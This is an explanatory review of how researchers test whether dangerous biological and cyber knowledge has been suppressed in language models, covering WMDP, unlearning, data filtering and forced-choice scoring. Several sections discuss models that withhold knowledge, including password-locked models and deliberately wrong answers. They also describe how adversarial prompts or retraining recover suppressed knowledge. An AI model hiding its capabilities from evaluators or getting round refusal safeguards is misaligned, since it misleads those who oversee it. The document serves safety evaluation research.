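# Evaluating hazardous-knowledge suppression in language models: benchmarks and forced-choice scoring

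## What suppression means and what a test of it must show

Hazardous-knowledge suppression means keeping dangerous knowledge out of a large language model or stopping the model from sharing it with users. The main concern is knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

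Researchers usually report the success of these measures as a low score on a multiple-choice test. The standard test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public set of four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also run a retained-knowledge test, most often MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to check that the model kept unrelated knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which proposes one such measure, follows the usual interpretation that lower WMDP accuracy means stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy means better preserved usefulness. Inferring forgetting from low WMDP accuracy can be a mistake, because a model can choose wrong answers for reasons other than ignorance. A score's validity is the degree to which it supports the conclusion drawn from it.

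### From next-token probabilities to a test score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "Bread dough rises because of the", a decent model might give "yeast" a probability of 0.7 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

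The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then train the base model on example conversations and human ratings of its replies to produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers a question or declines to. Results from the two kinds of model are not interchangeable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their own models of 6.9 billion parameters and left out instruction tuning because their tests called for single answers and no conversation.

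A four-choice benchmark gives the model a question with four options and measures how often it picks the right one. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) count the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. Random guessing would score about 25%, the chance level, and a suppression method looks successful when it lowers the score to near that level.

We say a model "knows" something if its weights hold information that can be used to get the right answer more often than guessing would, either through some prompt or through some reading of the model's internal activity.

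### Four ways to suppress knowledge

Refusal training is part of ordinary post-training. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, so it refuses dangerous questions it would otherwise have answered. This training does not target the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues want something stronger because the knowledge is still available once an adversarial prompt gets past the refusal.

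Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. Li and colleagues propose a method that uses a forget corpus, which represents the unwanted knowledge, and ordinary encyclopedia text. Training minimises the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The first term pushes the model's internal activity on the forget corpus towards that of a novice in the subject, the second keeps its activity on ordinary text close to the original, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

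Circuit breaking also trains on a harmful and a harmless set of texts. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, developers add small trainable modules at several layers and train them to keep the model's internal activity on harmless text unchanged while forcing its activity on harmful text into a direction at right angles to the original. This is meant to scramble the model's processing whenever the harmful subject comes up. Circuit breaking is similar to unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss both as capability suppression.

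Pretraining data filtering comes before all of this. Developers remove documents on the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter used a list of keywords and discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But filters make mistakes, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says developers therefore cannot avoid choosing between leaving some dangerous text in and throwing useful text out. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models used it.

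### Hosted models and downloadable weights

What a test must show depends on who might misuse the model and what they can access. Li and colleagues wrote with a hosted model in mind, which users reach only through an application or a programming interface. An attacker then sees the output text and perhaps the token probabilities, but not the model's internal activity. The provider can screen requests and replies, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could restore dangerous knowledge, so Li and colleagues suggest that the provider apply unlearning after fine-tuning and before serving the model. To claim successful suppression in a hosted model is to claim that no prompt a user can send will bring the knowledge out.

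Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it where the developer cannot monitor it, inspect its internal activity and train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of a closed model's weights would put its developer in the same position, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025. In either case, the claim of suppression has to be about how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it.

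The methods differ widely on that measure. Targeted retraining can often recover unlearned knowledge, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia text, whereas their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the suppressed subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) achieved more resistance than filtering alone provides. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in and, during pretraining on a filtered corpus, interleaved steps that pushed the model away from it. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model that was only filtered to catch up with an unfiltered one. Two models can therefore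 have the same score at release but require very different amounts of retraining to undo the suppression.

### What can lie behind a low score

Suppose a developer wants a model with no knowledge of baking, and tests for this with 100 four-choice questions. One question is "What makes bread dough rise?", with the choices salt, yeast, sugar and water. Each of the letters A to D is the correct answer to 25 questions.

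Model N was trained on no texts about baking. On a test of 100 four-option questions about baking, it gives the four letters nearly equal probabilities, so its top choice is arbitrary and it gets about 25 questions right. Model K was trained on thousands of recipes, then went through suppression training that left it with a strong bias towards the letter A whenever baking comes up. It answers A every time and gets exactly 25 right, because A is the correct answer to 25 of the questions. Both models score about 25%, but if the developer asks both models why dough rises, without giving any options, Model K's answer explains the role of yeast and gas, while Model N's is made up.

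At least five different states of a model can produce a score near chance, and each gives different results on other tests. For example, Model N never learned the subject, while Model K has the knowledge but doesn't show it when it must answer with a letter.

| State | Further observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the subject | Low scores in every format, no trace in the internal activity, and slow learning when someone trains the model on the subject |
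| Suppression removed the knowledge | A high score before suppression, low scores in every format after it, and relearning no faster than in a model that never had the knowledge |
| The knowledge is present, but this question format does not reach it | A higher score after a change of wording, option order or scoring rule, or good free-form answers |
| The knowledge is present, but the model withholds it | Refusals or evasions in free-form answers, a right answer after some trigger or password, or internal activity that singles out the right option while the output names another |
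| Suppression damaged the model in general | Lower scores on unrelated subjects, or incoherent text |

A model can also be in different states on different questions, and its score averages over them. A model that knows the answers to 20 of the 100 baking questions and guesses on the other 80 will score about 40%, and so will one that has a faint idea about all of them.

Refusal, the most common form of withholding, hardly changes a model's letter score. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two instruction-tuned models of about 8 billion parameters on WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B refused some questions in most of its ten free-form attempts. With the options, it named a letter nearly every time, and it was right about as often on those questions as on the ones it had never refused. The suppression method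 in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar effect. On one model, it cut compliance with hazardous free-form requests by 91.4%, but accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP only fell from 49.32% to 48.01%. A model that refuses will therefore typically still have a high letter score, and anyone who treats that score as a measure of safe behaviour will judge the model less safe than its users would find it.

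A model that withholds its knowledge gets a low letter score only if it chooses wrong letters. Researchers have deliberately built models that do this, including "password-locked" ones that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, points out that a model hiding an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong output. But a score far below chance can reveal hiding. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser gets between 17 and 33 right about 95% of the time, so a model that gets 5 right is almost certainly avoiding answers it knows. To hide its knowledge without scoring below chance, a model has to get about a quarter of the questions right.

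General damage is easier to catch, at least when it is severe. When Li and colleagues applied LLMU, an older unlearning method, to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%. Their own method lowered the biology score to 29.3% and left the overall MMLU score at 57.0%, but accuracy fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which test introductory material that a developer would want to keep. Damage can also be limited to the suppressed subject, where it barely affects the MMLU score. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) notes that unlearned models often give unnatural replies, so it also measures how plausible the replies are.

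The hardest distinction to draw is between knowledge that suppression removed and knowledge that it only made inaccessible. Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring the ability back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. In Dingeto's tests, a reading of internal activity agreed with this division. The right answer could still be read from a circuit-broken model, but after unlearning it was no easier to read than the answer to a question the model had never known. Dingeto accepts, however, that light retraining can bring back some of the erased knowledge. The test therefore suits a hosted model that users cannot retrain, but it is too lenient for downloadable weights, so the same model can count as cleared of the knowledge in the first setting but not in the second.

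One prompt that reliably draws out the right answers proves that a model has the knowledge, but failing to find such a prompt, even after a hundred attempts, doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues say that their own attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

Inferring the state of a model's knowledge from its score takes several kinds of evidence. The way experts wrote the questions determines how closely knowing the answers relates to danger, and whether the options give the answers away. The scoring rule determines what counts as the model's answer. Reordering the options or leaving out the question itself can show that a score depends on something other than knowledge, and running the same model under different evaluation software shows how much of the score depends on the prompt and the scoring rule. Free-form answers come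 closest to what a user would see. Inspecting the model's internal activity and training it further can uncover knowledge that no answer reveals, but full inspection requires the weights, so outside researchers can rarely do it on a closed model.

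## What the benchmarks ask and how far scores stand for hazard

An exam on how to make a biological weapon would be unsafe to publish because its questions and answers would help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore built WMDP from proxy questions, which test knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A WMDP score is evidence of how dangerous a model is only if proxy knowledge and dangerous knowledge are correlated, both in ordinary models and in models whose knowledge someone has tried to suppress.

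### How experts wrote the questions

Li and colleagues started from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker must take and where a language model could help. Their threat model for biology covers an attack from the initial idea, through designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. They focused on agents that could cause a pandemic, because they expect most of the new risk from biotechnology to come from easier access to such agents. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The dataset cost over $200,000 to develop.

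A question can cover a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the knowledge it stands in for. Suppose a bakery wants to test whether a model has learned its secret sourdough recipe without printing the recipe in the test. A precursor question could cover how a starter culture changes over several days, which a baker has to understand before developing such a recipe. A neighbour question could cover a published recipe for a similar loaf, and a component question could cover what steam does to the crust. In WMDP, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones. The chemistry questions cover neighbours, which are topics just outside the sensitive ones, and the cybersecurity questions cover components of an attack.

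Wrong answers on WMDP vary in how strongly they suggest that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. A wrong answer about a necessary component of a hazardous procedure is good evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the whole. A wrong answer about a similar published procedure is much weaker evidence, since the model could have learned the hazardous one without it. Failure on precursor questions is also weak evidence, because a language model can memorise a finished procedure without the research that led to it. WMDP accuracy averages over all three kinds of question.

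Before publication, Li and colleagues dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Lawyers also helped check the dataset against US export rules. Li and colleagues favoured offensive over defensive knowledge because otherwise a developer who removed everything the test covers would also remove things like biosafety procedures.

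The version that Li and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2024 has 3,668 questions (an earlier release had 4,157). Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio, fall into six categories:

- dual-use virology (228 questions)
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning research that makes existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease (233)
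- viral vector research, on viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy (228)
- expanding access, on what would make it easier to obtain pathogens (135)
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, mostly history
- reverse genetics and easy editing, which includes the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic sequence (449 together with the bioweapons category)

The coverage is uneven because Li and colleagues limited their questions where the danger was greatest. Their questions about releasing an agent, for instance, come only from past cases. They also write that their questions on building an agent mainly test knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches. A model's lack of this knowledge does little by itself to hinder an attacker. The test is useful only if a model that lacks these easily found facts also lacks facts that are hard to find.

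### What the authors infer from a score

Li and colleagues believe that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't think a high score necessarily makes a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the series of steps that a weapon requires.

To infer from a low score that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, we must assume first that it lacks the proxy knowledge, and second that a model without the proxy knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. Model K, which has the knowledge of how bread rises but always answers A, shows how the first assumption can fail. The second is plausible for an unmodified model, because both kinds of knowledge come from the same scientific literature, and a model trained on little of it will be weak on both. But suppression training that targets the proxy topics might remove them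 and leave dangerous facts that no question covers, so the correlation is least reliable in the models that researchers use WMDP to judge.

Li and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the questions out of the unlearning process. They train the model on scientific papers instead, so the unlearning has to generalise from those papers to the test. For biology, however, the forget corpus includes the papers from which experts wrote the questions. A low score after unlearning is therefore limited evidence about dangerous topics that those papers don't discuss.

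A common objection to measuring knowledge is that the real obstacles for attackers are materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't let us convert a score into a probability of harm. A rise in score from 40% to 60% could mean a large increase in risk or none, depending on what else an attacker lacks.

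*The WMDP Benchmark* publishes chemistry questions but doesn't try to unlearn chemistry, because the safety benefit is less certain to outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. For dual-use subjects, the paper suggests that a provider serve the unlearned model to ordinary users and give approved researchers access to the original.

### The first unlearning results

The unlearning method in the conference version is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It replaced CUT, the earlier release's method of steering internal activity towards that of a novice. When Li and colleagues investigated why CUT worked, they found that the novice direction was unnecessary. The effect came from making the activity much larger, which later layers then had trouble processing. RMU therefore pushes the activity towards a random direction. For a forget text $x$ of $L$ tokens, it minimises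 the average over the forget corpus of

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activity for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being trained, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how large the activity should become. As in CUT, a second term protects ordinary encyclopedia text. Training changes only three layers. The paper acknowledges that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, although linear probes (simple classifiers that read the internal activity) did only slightly better than chance.

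They applied RMU to three open models. The table shows scores before and after, in per cent except for the conversation test MT-Bench.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
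| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU's results were strong for their time. On Zephyr, it reduced the biology score much further than the older unlearning methods SCRUB and SSD, while lowering MMLU by one point. SCRUB brought the biology score down only to 43.8% and cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43. SSD left the biology score at 50.2% and lowered MMLU to 40.7%. The chemistry scores, which RMU didn't target, barely moved, so a general loss of ability to answer four-choice questions can't explain the drop in biology.

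But the biology scores didn't quite fall to chance. Blind guessing would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on 1,273 questions 95% of the time, and all three models stayed above that range. Suppose a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly from knowledge and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$. On this assumption, Zephyr answered 52% of the questions from knowledge before RMU and 8% after it, while Mixtral went from 66% to 12%. The remaining above-chance score may reflect surviving knowledge or shortcuts, such as picking the longest option.

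The main weakness is in virology, where Zephyr and Yi dropped to about chance on MMLU's introductory questions. Li and colleagues trace this to the encyclopedia text used in the second term of the training loss, which gave RMU no examples of harmless virology to protect. They had collected biology papers for that purpose, but RMU worked better when the texts to keep were very different from the texts to forget, since similar texts could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. RMU's low WMDP-Bio scores thus reflect lost knowledge across a whole area of biology, not only its hazardous part.

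### The check on withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested the proxy claim directly, using 122 biology questions that they had removed while building the dataset and kept private because of their sensitive content. To see whether unlearning the public topics also affects more dangerous ones, they scored Zephyr on the private questions and on WMDP-Bio before and after RMU. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar both times. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

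After RMU, Zephyr no longer answered most of the private questions correctly, which is some evidence for the proxy claim. If it had still done so, researchers would have had to conclude that a low public score can coexist with dangerous knowledge.

This evidence is limited, though. The experiment covers one model and one unlearning method. With 122 questions, the margin of error on each private score is about 8 percentage points either way, so a moderate gap between the two sets could have gone unnoticed. Both sets also came from the same project and used the same four-choice format, so accuracy would have fallen on both in the same way if RMU had merely damaged the model's ability to choose a letter on virology questions, as in Model K's case with baking.

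A more serious problem is that RMU also lowered Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%. By the reasoning of the check, those textbook questions would also count as a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. A method that disrupts a whole subject lowers scores on every test of that subject, however little the questions have in common with the dangerous material. A better test would use a method that removed the topics in WMDP-Bio but kept the rest of virology. Researchers could then see whether accuracy on the private questions fell with the public score or held steady with the textbook score.

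Similar accuracy before unlearning also adds little evidence, because two tests can be equally hard for Zephyr without covering the same knowledge. Comparing private and public scores across many models would be more informative, especially if the models had similar general ability but different exposure to the relevant literature. Li and colleagues say they have shown that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but their data do not establish this. They measured answers to questions and did not have anyone try to use the model for a task.

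### Do the questions match the forget corpus?

Unlearning research often assumes that the forget corpus contains what the questions test. If it doesn't, a method could remove everything the model learned from the corpus and still leave the WMDP score high. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *SHRED*, which introduces a new unlearning method. For each WMDP question in biology and cybersecurity, they searched the matching forget corpus for words from the correct answer that had at least seven characters, excluding common function words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

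A text can share a word with a question without containing knowledge that helps answer it, so Hu and colleagues read the first five matches in cybersecurity. In four of them, the word had nothing to do with the question. As a harmless parallel, a question about why dough rises might match a text about rising temperatures in an oven factory. In the fifth, the corpus contained information that would help with the answer. From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus covers about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

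That estimate is very rough. One genuine match in five would put the figure at about 9% of the questions, but a sample of five is compatible with anything from below 1% to about a third. The word search can also miss real overlap. For example, a corpus that explained how yeast makes dough rise would not produce a match for the answer "yeast", because the word has only five letters. The true figure could therefore be higher than the 46.1% that Hu and colleagues call an upper bound.

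The case for a mismatch in cybersecurity is still fairly good, because many of those questions require working out what a piece of code does, a skill that no particular document supplies. In biology, however, high word overlap is to be expected from a forget corpus that includes the papers behind the questions, and Hu and colleagues didn't check any biology matches by hand. Their analysis is therefore no reason to think that WMDP-Bio and its corpus are badly matched.

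The mismatch may explain why unlearning methods differ so much on the cybersecurity questions. SHRED finds the least predictable words in each forget text, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms, and trains the model to stop predicting them while leaving the rest alone. This lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points, whereas RMU lowered it by almost 16 in Li and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues, who developed SHRED, argue that RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including questions that the corpus never covered. They treat WMDP as outside SHRED's intended scope. However, they had an interest in finding such an explanation, and SHRED may simply be weaker at this kind of task.

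If they are right, a larger drop on WMDP doesn't always mean more thorough forgetting of the chosen texts. That may not matter to a developer worried about misuse, since a model that can't reason about cyberattacks is less useful to an attacker, whatever the cause. But it matters a great deal for claims about precision, because a method that removes only what the corpus contains will look less effective on the cybersecurity test than one that damages the model's knowledge of the entire field.

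### Harder biology tests and how developers use them

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 82.2% on WMDP-Bio. A stronger model could therefore gain at most 18 points, and fewer if some official answers are wrong. That leaves little room to rank the best models of 2026 by their knowledge of biology. The ceiling is less of a problem in research on suppression, where researchers measure how far a score falls from, say, 70% towards 25%.

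Developers have turned to harder tests to measure how capable new models are. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, evaluates an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters on four tests of biological knowledge, none of which is WMDP.

| Test | Subject | What counts as a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (for comparison) | Proxies for weapons-related biology | The one right option of four |
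| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Every true statement from a list of four to ten, and no false one |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology, including practical laboratory problems | Every true statement, and no false one |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Pathogens that infect people | Every true statement, and no false one |
| World-Class Biology | Research scenarios that call for rare expert knowledge | A written answer that a jury of three language models accepts |

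The three tests with lists of statements use exact-match scoring. If $S_i$ is the set of true statements in question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selects, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{S}_i = S_i\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a question with four statements right about 6% of the time and one with ten statements right about 0.1% of the time. Guessing therefore contributes much less than it does on WMDP.

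The exact-match rule also makes a low score harder to interpret. If a question has six statements about why a loaf collapsed in the oven, a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). If suppression reduces its accuracy on single statements to 75%, the score falls to 18%, although the model still knows a good deal about the subject. Exact-match tests are good at identifying very capable models, but a drop in the score can make suppression look far more complete than it is.

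Refusals cause a similar difficulty. Reflection AI counts them as wrong answers on the three exact-match tests and doesn't report how many there were. A model that refused half the questions and answered the rest correctly would get the same score as one that tried them all and got half wrong. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI reports both the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered. Anyone using a biology test to judge suppression needs to separate refusals from wrong answers in this way.

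The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, is the best known of the four. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge.

Open models have reached a similar position on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that reports the human results, says that a score of 33% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions from their own fields. All 13 open models that Reflection AI tested scored higher. Kimi K3 led with 59.3%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 59.0%. Beam came eighth with 48.5%, and the lowest score was 43.2%. The test has only 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is small enough to separate the top of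 this group from the bottom, but too large to reliably rank models with neighbouring scores.

Despite Beam's score, Reflection AI rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat beyond comparable open-weight models. This rating measures marginal risk, so a model can beat most experts and still get the lowest level of concern if other downloadable models are just as good. The approach makes sense for deciding whether one more release changes anything, but if every developer follows it, knowledge can increase across all models without any single release appearing to add much.

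Reflection AI states that scores on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or make a user better at experiments. It considers these scores together with more specialised tests, including tasks in which the model uses software tools. Li and colleagues likewise hold that a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

None of this measures suppression of knowledge. Reflection AI says it filtered Beam's pretraining data for duplicates, personal information and material unsuitable for work, and it leaves targeted detection of individual harms to future models. Beam's main protection against misuse is refusal training. Across several categories of harm, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI thus tests Beam's knowledge of biology separately from its willingness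 to answer.

### What happened when novices used the models

Knowledge tests can't show whether a model helps a person do anything in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues investigated this in a randomised trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and let 76 of them use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test and two other biology benchmarks.

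Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no teaching in the laboratory techniques. They had to choose their own methods and find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

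Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The group with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

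The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and independent forecasters had also expected far higher rates than those observed. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result rules out a very large effect in this setting but doesn't show whether models gave a moderate benefit or none.

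Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. The novice participants may have lacked the background to notice these errors or ask better questions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show hand movements and what healthy cells look like. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

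The trial supports the cautious half of Li and colleagues' position on knowledge scores. Models that did very well on biology questions did not enable most novices to complete the work, so a high score poorly predicts what an untrained user will achieve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025. Its results also do not apply to trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

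The trial provides no direct evidence about low scores. Everyone in the group with model access had very knowledgeable models, so the trial can't show whether models with less biological knowledge would have helped them less. At most, it indicates the limit of what suppression could have achieved under these conditions, because removing a model's knowledge of biology can't take away more help than the model was giving. If access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, suppression could at best have cancelled that increase.

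A direct test would give one group an ordinary model and another group the same model after suppression. With completion rates as low as those seen here, researchers would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%. That is roughly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

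## How forced-choice log-likelihood scoring works

Li and colleagues measured WMDP accuracy with an evaluation harness, which is software that scores a model on a dataset using a fixed prompt, scoring rule and averaging method. The harness computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write one. This is called forced choice because one of the options always becomes the answer, even if the model would have written something else.

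### Why researchers force a choice

Written answers are hard to mark automatically because the same answer can take many forms. Asked what makes dough rise, a model might write "carbon dioxide", "CO2", "gas from the yeast" or a paragraph about fermentation. As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system researchers are trying to test. If a question has four fixed options, it can be marked by comparing the log-likelihoods the model assigns to them.

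Forced choice is also reproducible. The probabilities it relies on stay the same from run to run, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas a written reply often depends on randomly sampled tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a graduate mathematics test that uses multiple choice partly for this reason and partly because nobody has to extract an answer from free text.

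The method also works on base models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), who propose a standard for such tests in *OLMES*, note that tasks where the model must write its own answer give less useful information about small base models and models early in training. Research on data filtering depends on this advantage. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested models without instruction tuning.

Forced-choice scoring needs the model's token probabilities. According to Biderman and colleagues, many providers of hosted models don't reveal them, so outside evaluators must grade written answers or trust the developer's own figures. Forced choice is therefore easiest to apply to models with downloadable weights.

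### Building the prompt

Take an invented question about baking. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options and ends where the answer should begin:

```
Question: What does baker's yeast release that makes dough rise?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. nitrogen gas
 D. tiny grains of undissolved starch
Answer:
```

The harness then compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains the question but no options, and the harness compares the probabilities of the four full answer texts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also tests a hybrid form, where the prompt lists the options without letters and the harness scores the full texts. In the table, $q$ is the question, $L_i$ is the letter of option $i$, $a_i$ is its text, and $\ell_i$ is the number the harness computes for that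 option.

| Form | What the prompt contains | What the harness computes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | The question and the labelled options | $\ell_i = \log P(L_i \mid q, \text{labelled options})$ |
| Answer-text scoring | The question only | $\ell_i = \log P(a_i \mid q)$ |
| Hybrid | The question and the unlabelled options | $\ell_i = \log P(a_i \mid q, \text{unlabelled options})$ |

Letter scoring, which Li and colleagues used, is the closest to a human exam. It requires a skill besides knowledge of the subject, because the model has to match its answer to a letter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while answer-text scoring already showed that it had learned something. Larger models can also lack this skill. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B,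 with 20 billion parameters, scored 26.5% by letter and 72.4% by answer text on a set of easy school science questions. A letter score near chance is therefore weak evidence of ignorance unless the same model does well by letter on other subjects.

Answer-text scoring doesn't require this skill, but its prompt leaves out the alternatives. The method therefore can't handle an option such as "none of the above", whose meaning depends on the other options.

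The best form thus depends on the model. Qian and colleagues compared scoring setups on 26 models of 2 billion parameters and three models of 7 to 9 billion. They preferred setups in which scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. When setups differed only in the form of the question, answer-text scoring won 76% of comparisons on the small models and letter scoring won 20%. On the larger models, answer-text scoring won 61% and letter scoring 38%. Qian and colleagues regard this change as suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

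A prompt may also begin with a few solved examples, which show a base model what kind of continuation to produce. Li and colleagues gave none. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues recommend five, chosen by hand to balance the correct letters, since examples with four A answers and one B could bias the model towards A.

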